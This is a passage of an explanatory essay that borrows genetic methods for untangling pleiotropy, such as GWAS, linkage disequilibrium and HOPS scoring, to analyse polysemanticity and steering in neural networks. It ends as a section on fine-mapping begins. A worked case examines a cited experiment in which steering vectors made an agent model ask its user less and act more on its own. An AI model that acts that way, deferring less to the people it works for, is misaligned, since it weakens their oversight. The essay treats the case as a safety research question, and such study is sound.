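# What genetic methods for untangling pleiotropy could teach mechanistic interpretability

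## Background: variants and traits, network components and behaviours

Pleiotropy occurs when a single gene affects more than one trait. A well-known case is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder caused by mutations in one gene on chromosome 12. The gene codes for an enzyme that processes the amino acid phenylalanine. Without a working enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the body, and the disorder harms seemingly unrelated parts of it, including the nervous system and the skin.

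Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, faces a similar difficulty. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, the neuron responds to two unrelated things rather than to something cats and cars have in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

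Geneticists and interpretability researchers both want to attribute an outcome to one part of a system whose parts each affect many outcomes. Geneticists have built statistical methods for this, which may also be useful for neural networks. Judging whether they are requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Variants, genes and traits

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of it that codes for a product, usually a protein. Most of the sequence is the same in everyone, and a variant is a place where people differ. The most common kind is the single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, a difference of one letter. A SNP typically comes in two versions, or alleles. Since people carry two copies of most chromosomes, each person has zero, one or two copies of a given allele, and geneticists use this count in their statistics. A trait is anything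 measurable about a person, such as height, cholesterol level or whether they have a disease.

Bush and Moore (2012), in *Chapter 11*, a primer on genetic association studies, note that most single-nucleotide variants (SNPs) have minimal impact on biology and that geneticists use them mainly as markers for a region of the genome. Linking a variant to a trait therefore does not show which gene is responsible, or even whether the variant has any effect.

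Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, are caused by rare variants with large effects in a single gene. Common diseases mostly involve many variants, each of which typically multiplies a person's risk by between 1.2 and 2 (Bush and Moore). Height is an extreme case. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* (Huang, McLean and Franke, 2025) cites a 2022 study that found 12,111 independent SNPs associated with it. The mapping between genes and traits is therefore many-to-many, since a trait can depend on a great many genes and a gene can affect several traits.

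### Testing variants one at a time

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) is the standard way to find variants that go with a trait. Researchers collect the genotypes of many people, measure the trait in each of them, and test every variant separately. For a quantitative trait such as height, each test is a simple regression. Let *y* be the list of everyone's trait values and *x* the list of their allele counts at one variant, both shifted to have an average of zero. In the notation of Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model*, the test for that variant yields three numbers:

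- effect estimate: b̂ = xᵀy / xᵀx
- standard error: s = √[ (y − xb̂)ᵀ(y − xb̂) / (N xᵀx) ], where N is the number of people
- z-score: z = b̂ / s

The effect estimate is the slope of the regression line, or how much the trait changes on average with each extra copy of the allele. The standard error measures how much that slope would vary from one sample of people to the next. The z-score is the effect estimate divided by its standard error. If each copy of an allele is associated with an extra 0.5 cm of height, with a standard error of 0.05 cm, then z is 10, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For a yes-or-no trait such as a disease, researchers use logistic regression, and the output has the same form. They usually also adjust for age, sex and ancestry. Ancestry matters because allele frequencies and disease rates both differ between populations, so a variant can be associated with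 a disease only because both are associated with ancestry.

The usual significance threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for so many tests, because half a million variants with no effect would yield about 25,000 false positives. One simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500,000 variants, Bush and Moore get a threshold of 1 in 10 million. Most of the field uses 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a z-score of about 5.5 in either direction.

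Geneticists call the resulting table, which has one row per variant, summary statistics. The table contains nothing about any individual, so researchers can share it where privacy rules would stop them from sharing genotypes. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* (Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database that by July 2024 held 625,113 associations with more than 15,000 traits, along with over 85,000 full sets of summary statistics. Its standard file format requires each variant's position, its two alleles, the effect estimate, the standard error, the allele frequency and the p-value. Many later methods need only these tables and an estimate of how the variants correlate.

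### Why the neighbours light up too

That correlation is the main reason a GWAS cannot identify causes by itself. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches. Chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form, a process called recombination, but a swap seldom falls between two variants that lie close together. Neighbouring variants therefore tend to be inherited together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD) and usually report it as *r*, the ordinary correlation coefficient, or as its square.

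In a GWAS, a variant that has no effect on a trait can still be associated with it by correlating with a neighbour that does affect it. *MARS*, a paper on association testing, shows that if the causal variant has an expected test statistic of λ, a non-causal neighbour whose correlation with it is *r* has an expected statistic of *r*λ. If λ = 10, a neighbour with *r* = 0.9 has an expected z-score of 9, and one with *r* = 0.6 has an expected z-score of 6, which still passes the genome-wide threshold. Because λ grows with sample size, more data makes the association more certain but also brings more weakly correlated neighbours past the threshold.

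Wang and Huang (2022) point out in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* that, because of LD, a single causal variant can make hundreds or thousands of others associate with the trait. They also cite experiments suggesting that most variants with significant p-values have no detectable effect when altered. Bush and Moore report that 500,000 to a million well-chosen SNPs capture over 80% of the common variation in people of European descent, so studies can save money by leaving the other variants unmeasured, though the causal variant may be among them.

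The variant with the strongest signal may not be causal. Wang and Huang simulated 300 people with two causal variants of equal strength and one non-causal variant that correlated with both. In single-variant tests, the non-causal variant had an estimated effect of 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the causal variants. In a second simulation, two correlated causal variants pushed the trait in opposite directions and largely masked each other's effects. Their p-values were 0.06 and 0.007, too weak for a GWAS to detect either.

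LD also differs between populations. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* uses the term "proxy" for a variant that is associated with a trait only because it correlates with the cause, and notes that its association can fail to replicate in a population where that correlation is absent. Similarly, a neural network unit that only correlates with the real cause on one set of inputs may not correlate with it on another.

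### Neurons, heads and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers it receives. This list can be treated as a vector, a point or arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token at every layer.

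The two main parts of a transformer layer are a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in the feed-forward block. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any single coordinate of an activation vector. A common type of attention head is the previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one.

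Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates for study because they are built into the network and easy to list, like the variants on a genotyping chip. But a network may not divide its work along these lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls splitting a network into its architectural parts the naive approach, since neurons and attention heads are both often polysemantic. One function can also be spread over several parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a model with a clear previous-token head and splits the weights that control attention into learned pieces. One piece had its largest share in that head but extended into others. Removing it destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong or moderate.

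For this reason, many researchers study directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.6 times another's. A network can use a direction to represent something that no single neuron represents.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. A 100-dimensional space can hold at most 100 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. A network can assign a feature to each of these directions, but the features then interfere, because activating one slightly activates other features whose directions overlap with its own.

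Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can really happen. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* = W*x* and then recover the original as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature *i*. When only feature *i* is on, the reading for some other feature *j*, before the bias *b* and the ReLU, is (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ. That is the interference. A negative bias can push a small false reading below zero, and the ReLU then deletes it.

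With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the result depended on how often features were active. If they were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network began to store more than five, at first in opposed pairs, each along a single line, and later in more complicated arrangements. This works because two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. The neuron for cats and cars fits this account, since few photographs are close-ups of both. However, superposition is not the only way for a neuron to become polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

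The interference term partly resembles the formula for LD, since both multiply a real effect by an overlap. In the interference term, the overlap is an angle between two directions inside one network, whereas *r* in the LD formula is a correlation across people. The correlation between two components' activations across many inputs is a closer counterpart to LD. Superposition can produce that correlation, and so can the data, since words like "Paris" and "France" tend to appear in the same texts.

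If features lie along directions, researchers need some way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. In its basic form it takes an activation vector *a* and computes

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁),  â = W₂f + b₂

with training that minimises ‖a − â‖² + c Σ|fᵢ|.

The first equation is the encoder, which turns *a* into a much longer list *f*. The second is the decoder, which approximately rebuilds *a* from *f*. The term with *c* is the sparsity penalty, which penalises non-zero entries of *f* so that the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few entries out of thousands. Each column of W₂ is a direction, called a learned feature, and researchers hope that each has a single meaning. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how the method grew from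 over 4,000 learned features in a layer of 512 neurons to roughly 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

That training objective includes no term for what the network goes on to do, so Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. A learned feature may describe the activations well without contributing to a given behaviour, and a second training run may yield a different set of features.

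### Changing a component and measuring the result

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Mueller and colleagues write the basic measurement as

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the component, and *m* is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular next word. z₁ is the value the component takes on this input without intervention. The notation "do" means that the researcher sets the component to z₂ instead and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

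The main techniques differ in what they put in place of z₁. In ablation, z₂ is zero or the component's average over many inputs, so the component no longer carries information about the current input. In activation patching, z₂ comes from a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it into the Eiffel Tower run. If the probability of "Paris" drops, that head was carrying information the answer depended on.

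Steering adds to an activation rather than replacing it. The researcher picks a direction *v*, called a steering vector, and changes *a* to *a* + *kv*, where *k* sets the strength, hoping to produce more or less of some behaviour. In one case that Mueller and colleagues cite, researchers steered with a direction that represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

A common procedure is to intervene on each neuron or head in turn and rank the components by effect. In outline this is a GWAS, with components in place of variants and a behaviour in place of a trait. Its large advantage over a GWAS is that the researcher sets each component's value instead of relying on natural variation, so a component that merely correlates with the cause will show no effect.

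Even so, one-at-a-time tests can miss components that work in combination, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. When a researcher ablates an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so an important head can look unimportant. Mueller and colleagues also note that changing a whole layer often has side effects outside the intended scope. Changing a polysemantic neuron poses the same risk on a smaller scale, since turning it down to suppress the concept of cats may also make the model worse at handling cars.

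### Three questions from genetics

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no paper that compares pleiotropy with polysemanticity. The closest is *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which tests learned features with knockoffs, a statistical method that uses decoy variables to limit false discoveries. It also urges interpretability researchers to adopt standards like those in genomics. Other papers use neural networks to study the genome. *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020) trained networks to predict diabetes from people's variants, then used an interpretability technique to find which variants the predictions relied on. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) developed a more general framework for doing this. Most of the transfers considered below apply genetic methods to networks, which has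 little precedent, so they are proposals and are labelled as such.

These genetic methods address three questions that geneticists have learned to treat separately. One is which of several correlated candidates is the cause. In genetics, the candidates are the variants in one region of the genome, and the method is called fine-mapping. In a network, they might be a dozen learned features that all activate when a model refuses a request.

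When heart disease and cholesterol are both associated with the same stretch of DNA, one variant may affect both, or two nearby variants may each affect one. Geneticists use colocalization to distinguish these cases. An interpretability researcher faces the same problem when refusal and flattery both respond to changes in the same layer.

The last question is how large an effect is when the only available intervention has side effects. To estimate how much cholesterol itself contributes to heart disease, geneticists use variants that raise cholesterol as natural experiments, an approach called Mendelian randomization. Some of those variants also affect the heart in other ways, which distorts the estimate. Similarly, if a steering vector makes a model more confident but also changes its tone, it is hard to measure how confidence alone affects the model's answers.

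## Kinds of pleiotropy and kinds of polysemanticity

GWASs can link a variant to two traits for several reasons. The reason matters because changing one trait will change the other only in some cases. Geneticists distinguish three kinds of pleiotropy, each with a plausible counterpart in neural networks.

### Vertical, horizontal and spurious pleiotropy

In vertical pleiotropy, a variant affects one trait, which in turn affects the other. The causal diagram is a chain:

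variant → LDL cholesterol → heart disease

In *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a variant in the gene for apolipoprotein B that raises both LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, and the risk of heart disease. If LDL cholesterol causes the damage, any variant that raises it should also raise the risk, whichever gene the variant is in. Jordan, Verbanck and Do (2019) point out in *HOPS* that this makes the effects on the two traits correlate across many variants.

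In horizontal pleiotropy, the diagram has one arrow from the variant to trait A and another to trait B, with no arrow between the traits. A variant at ABO, the gene that determines blood type, is a likely example. In *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits*, von Berg, ten Dam and colleagues (2022) analysed 41 traits in 11 groups, such as cancers, lipids and smoking. After adjusting for the overall correlation between traits, they linked this variant to traits in seven of the groups, and a single causal chain is unlikely to run through so many.

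In spurious pleiotropy, the variant has no effect on at least one of the traits. The most common diagram shows two neighbouring variants that each affect one trait, and the variant under study, which affects neither trait but correlates with both neighbours through LD. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* (Woodward, Thorp and colleagues, 2024) adds flaws in study design and misclassified traits as sources. For example, if doctors misdiagnose some people with bipolar disorder as having schizophrenia, a variant that affects only bipolar disorder will seem to affect both disorders.

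Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found a possible case in yeast. They measured 167 features of cell shape in 374 strains descended from a cross between two wild yeasts, and found that a region of chromosome 15 influenced 64 of them. When they swapped the two parents' versions of a promising gene in that region, most features barely changed. Another gene there may affect all 64 features, or several neighbouring genes may each affect a few.

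Whether pleiotropy counts as vertical or horizontal depends partly on which traits researchers measure. In phenylketonuria, the nervous system damage and the skin changes do not cause each other, so the pleiotropy looks horizontal. But if phenylalanine level counts as a trait, the pleiotropy looks vertical, because the gene affects each symptom through that level. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues call the disorder vertical pleiotropy because their definition includes traits that share an influence.

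Two traits can also be related in both ways at once. Amente, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling horizontal and vertical Pleiotropy in genetic correlation estimation*, describe this with two equations, where *c* is the suspected cause and *y* the outcome:

c = β + ε
y = τc + α + e

Here β and α are the direct genetic effects on the two traits, ε and e are everything non-genetic, and τ is the effect of *c* on *y*. The total genetic effect on *y* is g = α + τβ, so the genetic covariance between the traits is

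cov(g, β) = cov(α, β) + τ·var(β)

The first term on the right is the horizontal part and the second is the vertical part. If cov(α, β) = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and var(β) = 0.4, the total is 0.3, of which 0.2 is vertical. The calculation requires a value for τ, usually from Mendelian randomization.

Amente and colleagues applied the model to metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and high blood sugar. The syndrome's genetic correlation with body mass index was vertical, which suggests that losing weight would lower the risk. Its correlation with C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was horizontal. Measuring that protein may help doctors identify people at risk, but lowering it probably would not reduce their risk.

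### Pleiotropic variants and pleiotropic genes

A gene can be pleiotropic even if none of its variants are. *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits* notes that the causal variants for different traits can fall within the same gene. One variant might change how much of a protein the liver makes, for example, while another changes how the protein works in the brain. A variant can also be pleiotropic even if none of the genes it affects are, because it can alter several genes that each influence a different trait. Woodward and colleagues distinguish variants that alter several genes at once from those that act on several traits through one gene.

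Pleiotropy is therefore more common among genes than among variants. *Genetic Pleiotropy in Complex Traits and Diseases* (Xu, Yang and Pei, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 4,000 GWASs that found pleiotropy in 63% of genes and 31% of SNPs. Von Berg and colleagues cite almost 10% for SNPs, so the percentages depend heavily on how researchers count.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. Suppose that ablating an attention head changes both how often a model refuses requests and how formal its answers are. The head is then pleiotropic, as a gene can be. But the head's output has many dimensions, and one direction in it might affect refusal while another affects formality. In that case, changing only one of those directions would change only one of the two behaviors.

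### How common is pleiotropy?

A simple count suggests that pleiotropy is widespread. *How Well Can Multivariate and Univariate GWAS Distinguish Between True and Spurious* points out that humans have just over 20,000 genes, while a single database lists more than 114,000 traits, each the level of a small molecule in the body. Many genes therefore probably influence more than one trait. The argument for superposition is similar, with dimensions in place of genes and features in place of traits.

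But many of those traits are nearly the same thing, and a variant that affects ten versions of one trait is not very pleiotropic. Jordan and colleagues designed the HOrizontal Pleiotropy Score (HOPS) to deal with this. They took GWAS results for 372 medical traits in 337,119 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and scored 767,057 variants. Each variant starts with a list *z* of 372 z-scores, one per trait. The method then "whitens" the list:

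z* = Σ^(−1/2) z

where Σ is the matrix of correlations between the traits' z-scores. Whitening replaces the original traits with uncorrelated combinations of them. Since vertical pleiotropy makes effects correlate across variants, whitening is meant to remove it and leave the horizontal kind.

Each variant then gets two scores. One measures the total size of its effects on the whitened traits, and the other counts how many whitened traits it affects. Jordan and colleagues adjusted both scores for LD and found 8,093 separate regions of the genome that were significantly pleiotropic by total effect size, and 2,859 by number of traits. More than half of the 2,859 had never appeared in the GWAS Catalog, apparently because they have many weak effects and no strong one.

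Most of this pleiotropy could be coincidence. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 100,000 of roughly a million independent places in the genome affect height. If 100 unrelated traits each depended on a tenth of the genome, the average place would affect ten of them by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the whitened results, keeping each trait's spread of effects but making the overlap between traits random. Compared with this baseline, no region stood out for the total size of its effects, and only 432 stood out for the number of traits they affected.

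When two traits are correlated, HOPS can score a variant that affects only one of them as more pleiotropic than a variant that affects both. Suppose the traits' z-scores have a correlation of 0.8. A variant with z-scores of 5 and 5 has whitened scores of about 3.7 and 3.7, while a variant with z-scores of 5 and 0 has whitened scores of about 7.5 and −3.7. HOPS in effect treats the one-trait variant as raising the first trait while holding down the other. Jordan and colleagues defend this treatment and note that only 6% of the variants reached significance for just one trait. Von Berg and colleagues consider it a serious problem, since HOPS offers no easy way to tell such variants from truly pleiotropic ones.

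Nothing in the calculation is specific to DNA, so a similar score for networks seems feasible, though this is only a proposal. A researcher would intervene on each component, measure the effects on a few hundred behaviours, whiten the results, and shuffle them to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. The shuffling matters most, because if a typical behaviour depends on a tenth of a network's components, one component could easily affect several behaviours by chance.

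Some geneticists think the overlap has a deeper cause in the dense networks that link genes. In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) observed that the signals for a complex trait are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the trait. Their omnigenic model divides genes into core genes, which affect a trait directly, and peripheral genes, which affect it by influencing the core genes. In this model, the networks are so dense that nearly any gene active in the relevant cells has at least a small effect on every trait those cells influence. In *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later formulated the model mathematically.

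One rival explanation is that diseases are polygenic because they combine many simpler processes, each with its own genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports evidence that this explanation is incomplete, since even a simple trait such as the level of urate in the blood can be hugely polygenic.

Critics object to different parts of the omnigenic model. According to *Peripheral gene interactions define interpretable clusters of core ASD genes*, Wray and colleagues warned against overemphasizing core genes. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* argues that gene networks are divided into modules, which confine most pleiotropy to particular pathways. The yeast data partly fit this view. The median region with any detectable effect influenced only 5 of the 167 features, though weaker effects may have gone undetected. Jordan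 and colleagues think their results broadly support the omnigenic model, but they note that very polygenic traits would overlap whatever the mechanism.

Something similar could be true of a transformer, whose components all read from and add to the same vectors. If nearly every component has a small effect on nearly every behaviour, a non-zero effect is weak evidence that a component does anything specific.

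### Two meanings of polysemanticity

A unit in a network can be polysemantic in what it responds to or in what it causes. Researchers study its responses by looking at which inputs activate it, and its effects by intervening on it.

A unit can be polysemantic in what activates it without being polysemantic in what it causes, and vice versa. A neuron that activates for both cat faces and car fronts might feed into a single later neuron that detects pairs of round shapes, and so affect only one behaviour. A neuron that activates only for French text might affect both the language of a model's reply and the currency it quotes prices in. Geneticists define pleiotropy by effects, so it corresponds to polysemanticity in what a unit causes, which a list of the inputs that activate the unit cannot show.

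Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a researcher can measure along them to read each feature without interference. There is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as features.

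If polysemanticity arises only because features don't line up with neurons, researchers can remove it by studying better-chosen directions. But under superposition, some interference remains whichever directions they study.

A unit may also look polysemantic because the researcher does not recognise the concept it represents. Someone who had never heard of oxidation might think that a neuron that responds to both rusting iron and burning candles represents two unrelated concepts.

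### Measuring polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, developed a score for how polysemantic a unit is in what it responds to. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier whose units are called channels. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then used CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to turn each patch into a vector, and sorted the vectors into between two and five clusters. The score has three parts:

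- *S* measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. S is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b).
- *Q* measures how closely the clusters match the images' labels, on a scale from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.
- *D* measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the gap between how well the cluster matches its best description and its second-best, out of 1,602 short texts.

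Each part can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recalculated it on 20 randomised versions of the data. For each part, they converted the difference between the real and randomised values into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. They then multiplied the three numbers, so a channel at chance level on all three scores 0.5³ = 0.125.

Scores were higher in the network's last block of layers than in the one before it. One high-scoring channel responded to columns in about half of its patches and to foliage in the rest, while a lower-scoring one responded consistently to dog faces. In the last block, the index separated real channels from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though one passage of the paper gives 0.599 for the same quantity.

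There are reasons to doubt these results. To randomise S, Gupta and Kumar rotated the patch vectors, but rotation doesn't change the distances between them. S should therefore be the same for real and rotated data, yet they report that S alone separated the two perfectly. D does not compare the clusters' names, so two clusters of dogs could both score well. The rankings were also unstable, since using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42.

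Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by pasting new patches over the patches that most activated each channel. Patches from the same cluster raised activation, and patches from the channel's other cluster lowered it. The drop is puzzling because a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both clusters. The experiment changed the channel's input and measured the channel itself, so it does not show what the channel causes.

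### What corresponds to what

Applying a genetic method to a network requires deciding what in the network corresponds to a person, a variant and so on. There are at least three ways to do this, depending on what varies.

| Genetics | Variation across prompts | Variation across interventions | Variation across trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One prompt | One run with chosen changes | One trained network |
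| Population | A collection of prompts | The set of changes tried | Networks trained from different random starts or data |
| Variant | A difference in a component's activation | A change the researcher makes to a component | A difference in a component's weights |
| Gene | The component | The component | The component, if it can be matched across networks |
| Trait | The output on that prompt | The output under that change | Average behaviour on a fixed test |
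| LD | Correlation between activations | Correlation between the chosen changes | Correlation between differences in weights |

Prompts are the easiest source of data, since a researcher can run millions of them through one network. They also produce many correlations between components, which is the problem that fine-mapping addresses. But the prompt influences both the component and the output, so the two can correlate even if the component has no effect on the output, much as ancestry can confound a GWAS.

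Interventions avoid this because the researcher decides how each component changes. If the researcher chooses the changes independently and at random, the counterpart of LD is close to zero. The main remaining problem is side effects, since changing one component may affect the output by several routes.

Separately trained networks are the most literal counterpart of a population, but training each one is practical only for small models. Their parts are also difficult to match. Two people have the same genes in the same places, but the tenth neuron in one network may have nothing in common with the tenth in another.

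The yeast study included a version of all three. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues measured about 800 genetically identical cells from each strain, which is like running many prompts through one network. They also compared strains, which is like comparing trained networks, and swapped single genes, which is an intervention.

Because they had data on both cells and strains, they could test which kind of pleiotropy they were seeing. If one trait affects another, or something else influences both, the two should correlate even among genetically identical cells. If a variant links two otherwise independent traits, they should correlate more strongly across strains than within them. Among pairs of features that shared at least one influential region, 43% correlated significantly more strongly across strains than within them, which suggests a good deal of horizontal pleiotropy. Vertical pleiotropy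 was also common, since features that correlated within strains were about twice as likely to share a region as those that did not.

The test can mislead when the relationship between two traits changes with circumstances. Cell size and the width of the neck between a cell and its bud are bound to be related, because the neck has to fit on the cell. Yet their correlation was 0.40 across strains and only 0.15 within them, which looks like horizontal pleiotropy. The correlation within strains was weak because every neck starts out narrow, even on a large cell. Correlations between a network's behaviours could similarly depend on the prompts.

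### A worked case: five steering vectors

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of an AI agent separately and found that they changed together. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, and the traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration (here, willingness to take risks).

For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out more or less of it. He ran them through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into learned features. He then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the kind of prompt from a weighted sum of those features. He passed the probe's weights through the autoencoder's decoder to get a steering vector.

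Yap tested the vectors on 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. He scored each run by simple rules:

- autonomy: 1 if the model never asked the user, otherwise 0
- deference: 1 if it asked at least once, otherwise 0
- tool use: the number of tool calls other than questions to the user
- persistence: the number of turns the model took
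- risk: the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files

The table below gives Cohen's *d* for steering at strength *k* = 2. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Each column is a vector and each row is a score.

| Score | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk-calibration vector | Deference vector |
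|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

All five vectors raised autonomy, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors had effects of 1.29 on autonomy but only 0.52 and 0.40 on their own traits. The persistence and deference vectors lowered their own traits. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly act on a single "agency axis", the tendency to act independently rather than defer to the user.

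For the persistence and risk-calibration vectors, the effect on autonomy may be spurious. A model that does nothing never asks the user a question, so it gets full marks for autonomy. Yap reports that the persistence vector, at this strength and above, suppressed questions without producing other actions. In the risk-calibration vector's best condition, the model made no tool calls in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. The figure of 1.29 also appears to be the highest the score allows. It results if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all 50 steered runs contained no question. Counting inactivity as autonomy would misclassify the trait, as happened with the misdiagnosed patients.

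This cannot explain the autonomy vector's effect. The vector cut the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, so the model did more by itself.

This effect could be vertical. The vector might make the model more inclined to act than to ask, which would then increase tool use. If so, every vector that raises autonomy should raise tool use proportionately, just as every variant that raises LDL cholesterol should raise the risk of heart disease. Dividing each vector's effect on tool use by its effect on autonomy gives 1.06 for the autonomy vector, 0.91 for the tool-use vector and 1.44 for the deference vector. With only 50 tasks, these ratios are similar enough to be consistent with a shared cause. The ratio is about 0.2 for the persistence and risk-calibration vectors, which is more evidence that their effect on autonomy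 is of a different kind.

There are also signs of horizontal pleiotropy. Under the autonomy vector at *k* = 2, the model ran code in 48% of its tool calls. Under the tool-use vector at *k* = 3, 88% of its calls were web searches. A single decision between asking and acting would not explain this difference.

Yap also found that the five vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and inferred that several distinct changes lead to the same behaviour. However, almost any two directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and most of these vectors act at different layers. The angles are therefore weak evidence about whether the vectors share a mechanism.

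Three further experiments could help settle the question. The first is to steer with random vectors of the same size. Yap's 36 conditions did not include any, and at *k* = 3 the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations it was added to. If random vectors also stop the model from asking questions, the drop in questions probably reflects general disruption. The second is to score inactivity separately, so that a run counts as autonomous only if the model attempts the task.

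The third would separate vertical from horizontal pleiotropy by removing the model's option to ask the user, whether through a tool or in plain text. With no choice left between asking and acting, a purely vertical effect on tool use should disappear. If the autonomy vector still made the model run more code, the vector would have to affect tool use by another route. This matters for safety because, if the effect is vertical, training the model to ask for help more often should also make it run less unrequested code. If the effect is horizontal, the two problems would need separate fixes.

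## Fine-mapping: which of several correlated candidates is the cause?

Geneticists use fine-mapping to try to identify the few variants in a GWAS region that actually affect the trait. This is hard mainly because some variants are almost impossible to tell apart. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* that a typical study contains many pairs of variants with a correlation above 0.99, including some pairs that match in every participant.

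If two variants always occur together in a population, no amount of data from that population can show which one affects a trait. Researchers can conclude only that at least one of them does. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four variants. Variants 1 and 2 are identical in everyone, as are variants 3 and 4, and only 1 and 4 affect the trait. The right conclusion is that 1 or 2 affects the trait, and so does 3 or 4.

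Most statistical methods give a different answer. The lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few non-zero effects, picks one combination, such as 1 and 3, without showing that others fit equally well. The related elastic net selects all four. Methods that limit the rate of false discoveries, such as knockoffs, select none, because no single variant is a safe choice. Wang and colleagues designed SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", to produce answers like "1 or 2, and also 3 or 4".

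### A single cause

SuSiE starts from a regression on all the variants at once:

y = Xb + e

Here *y* is the list of people's trait values, and X is a table with a row for each person and a column for each variant. The list *b* holds the variants' effects, and *e* is everything else that influences the trait. In this joint regression, unlike in a GWAS, a variant that is only a proxy has an effect of zero. Fine-mapping therefore means finding the non-zero entries of *b*.

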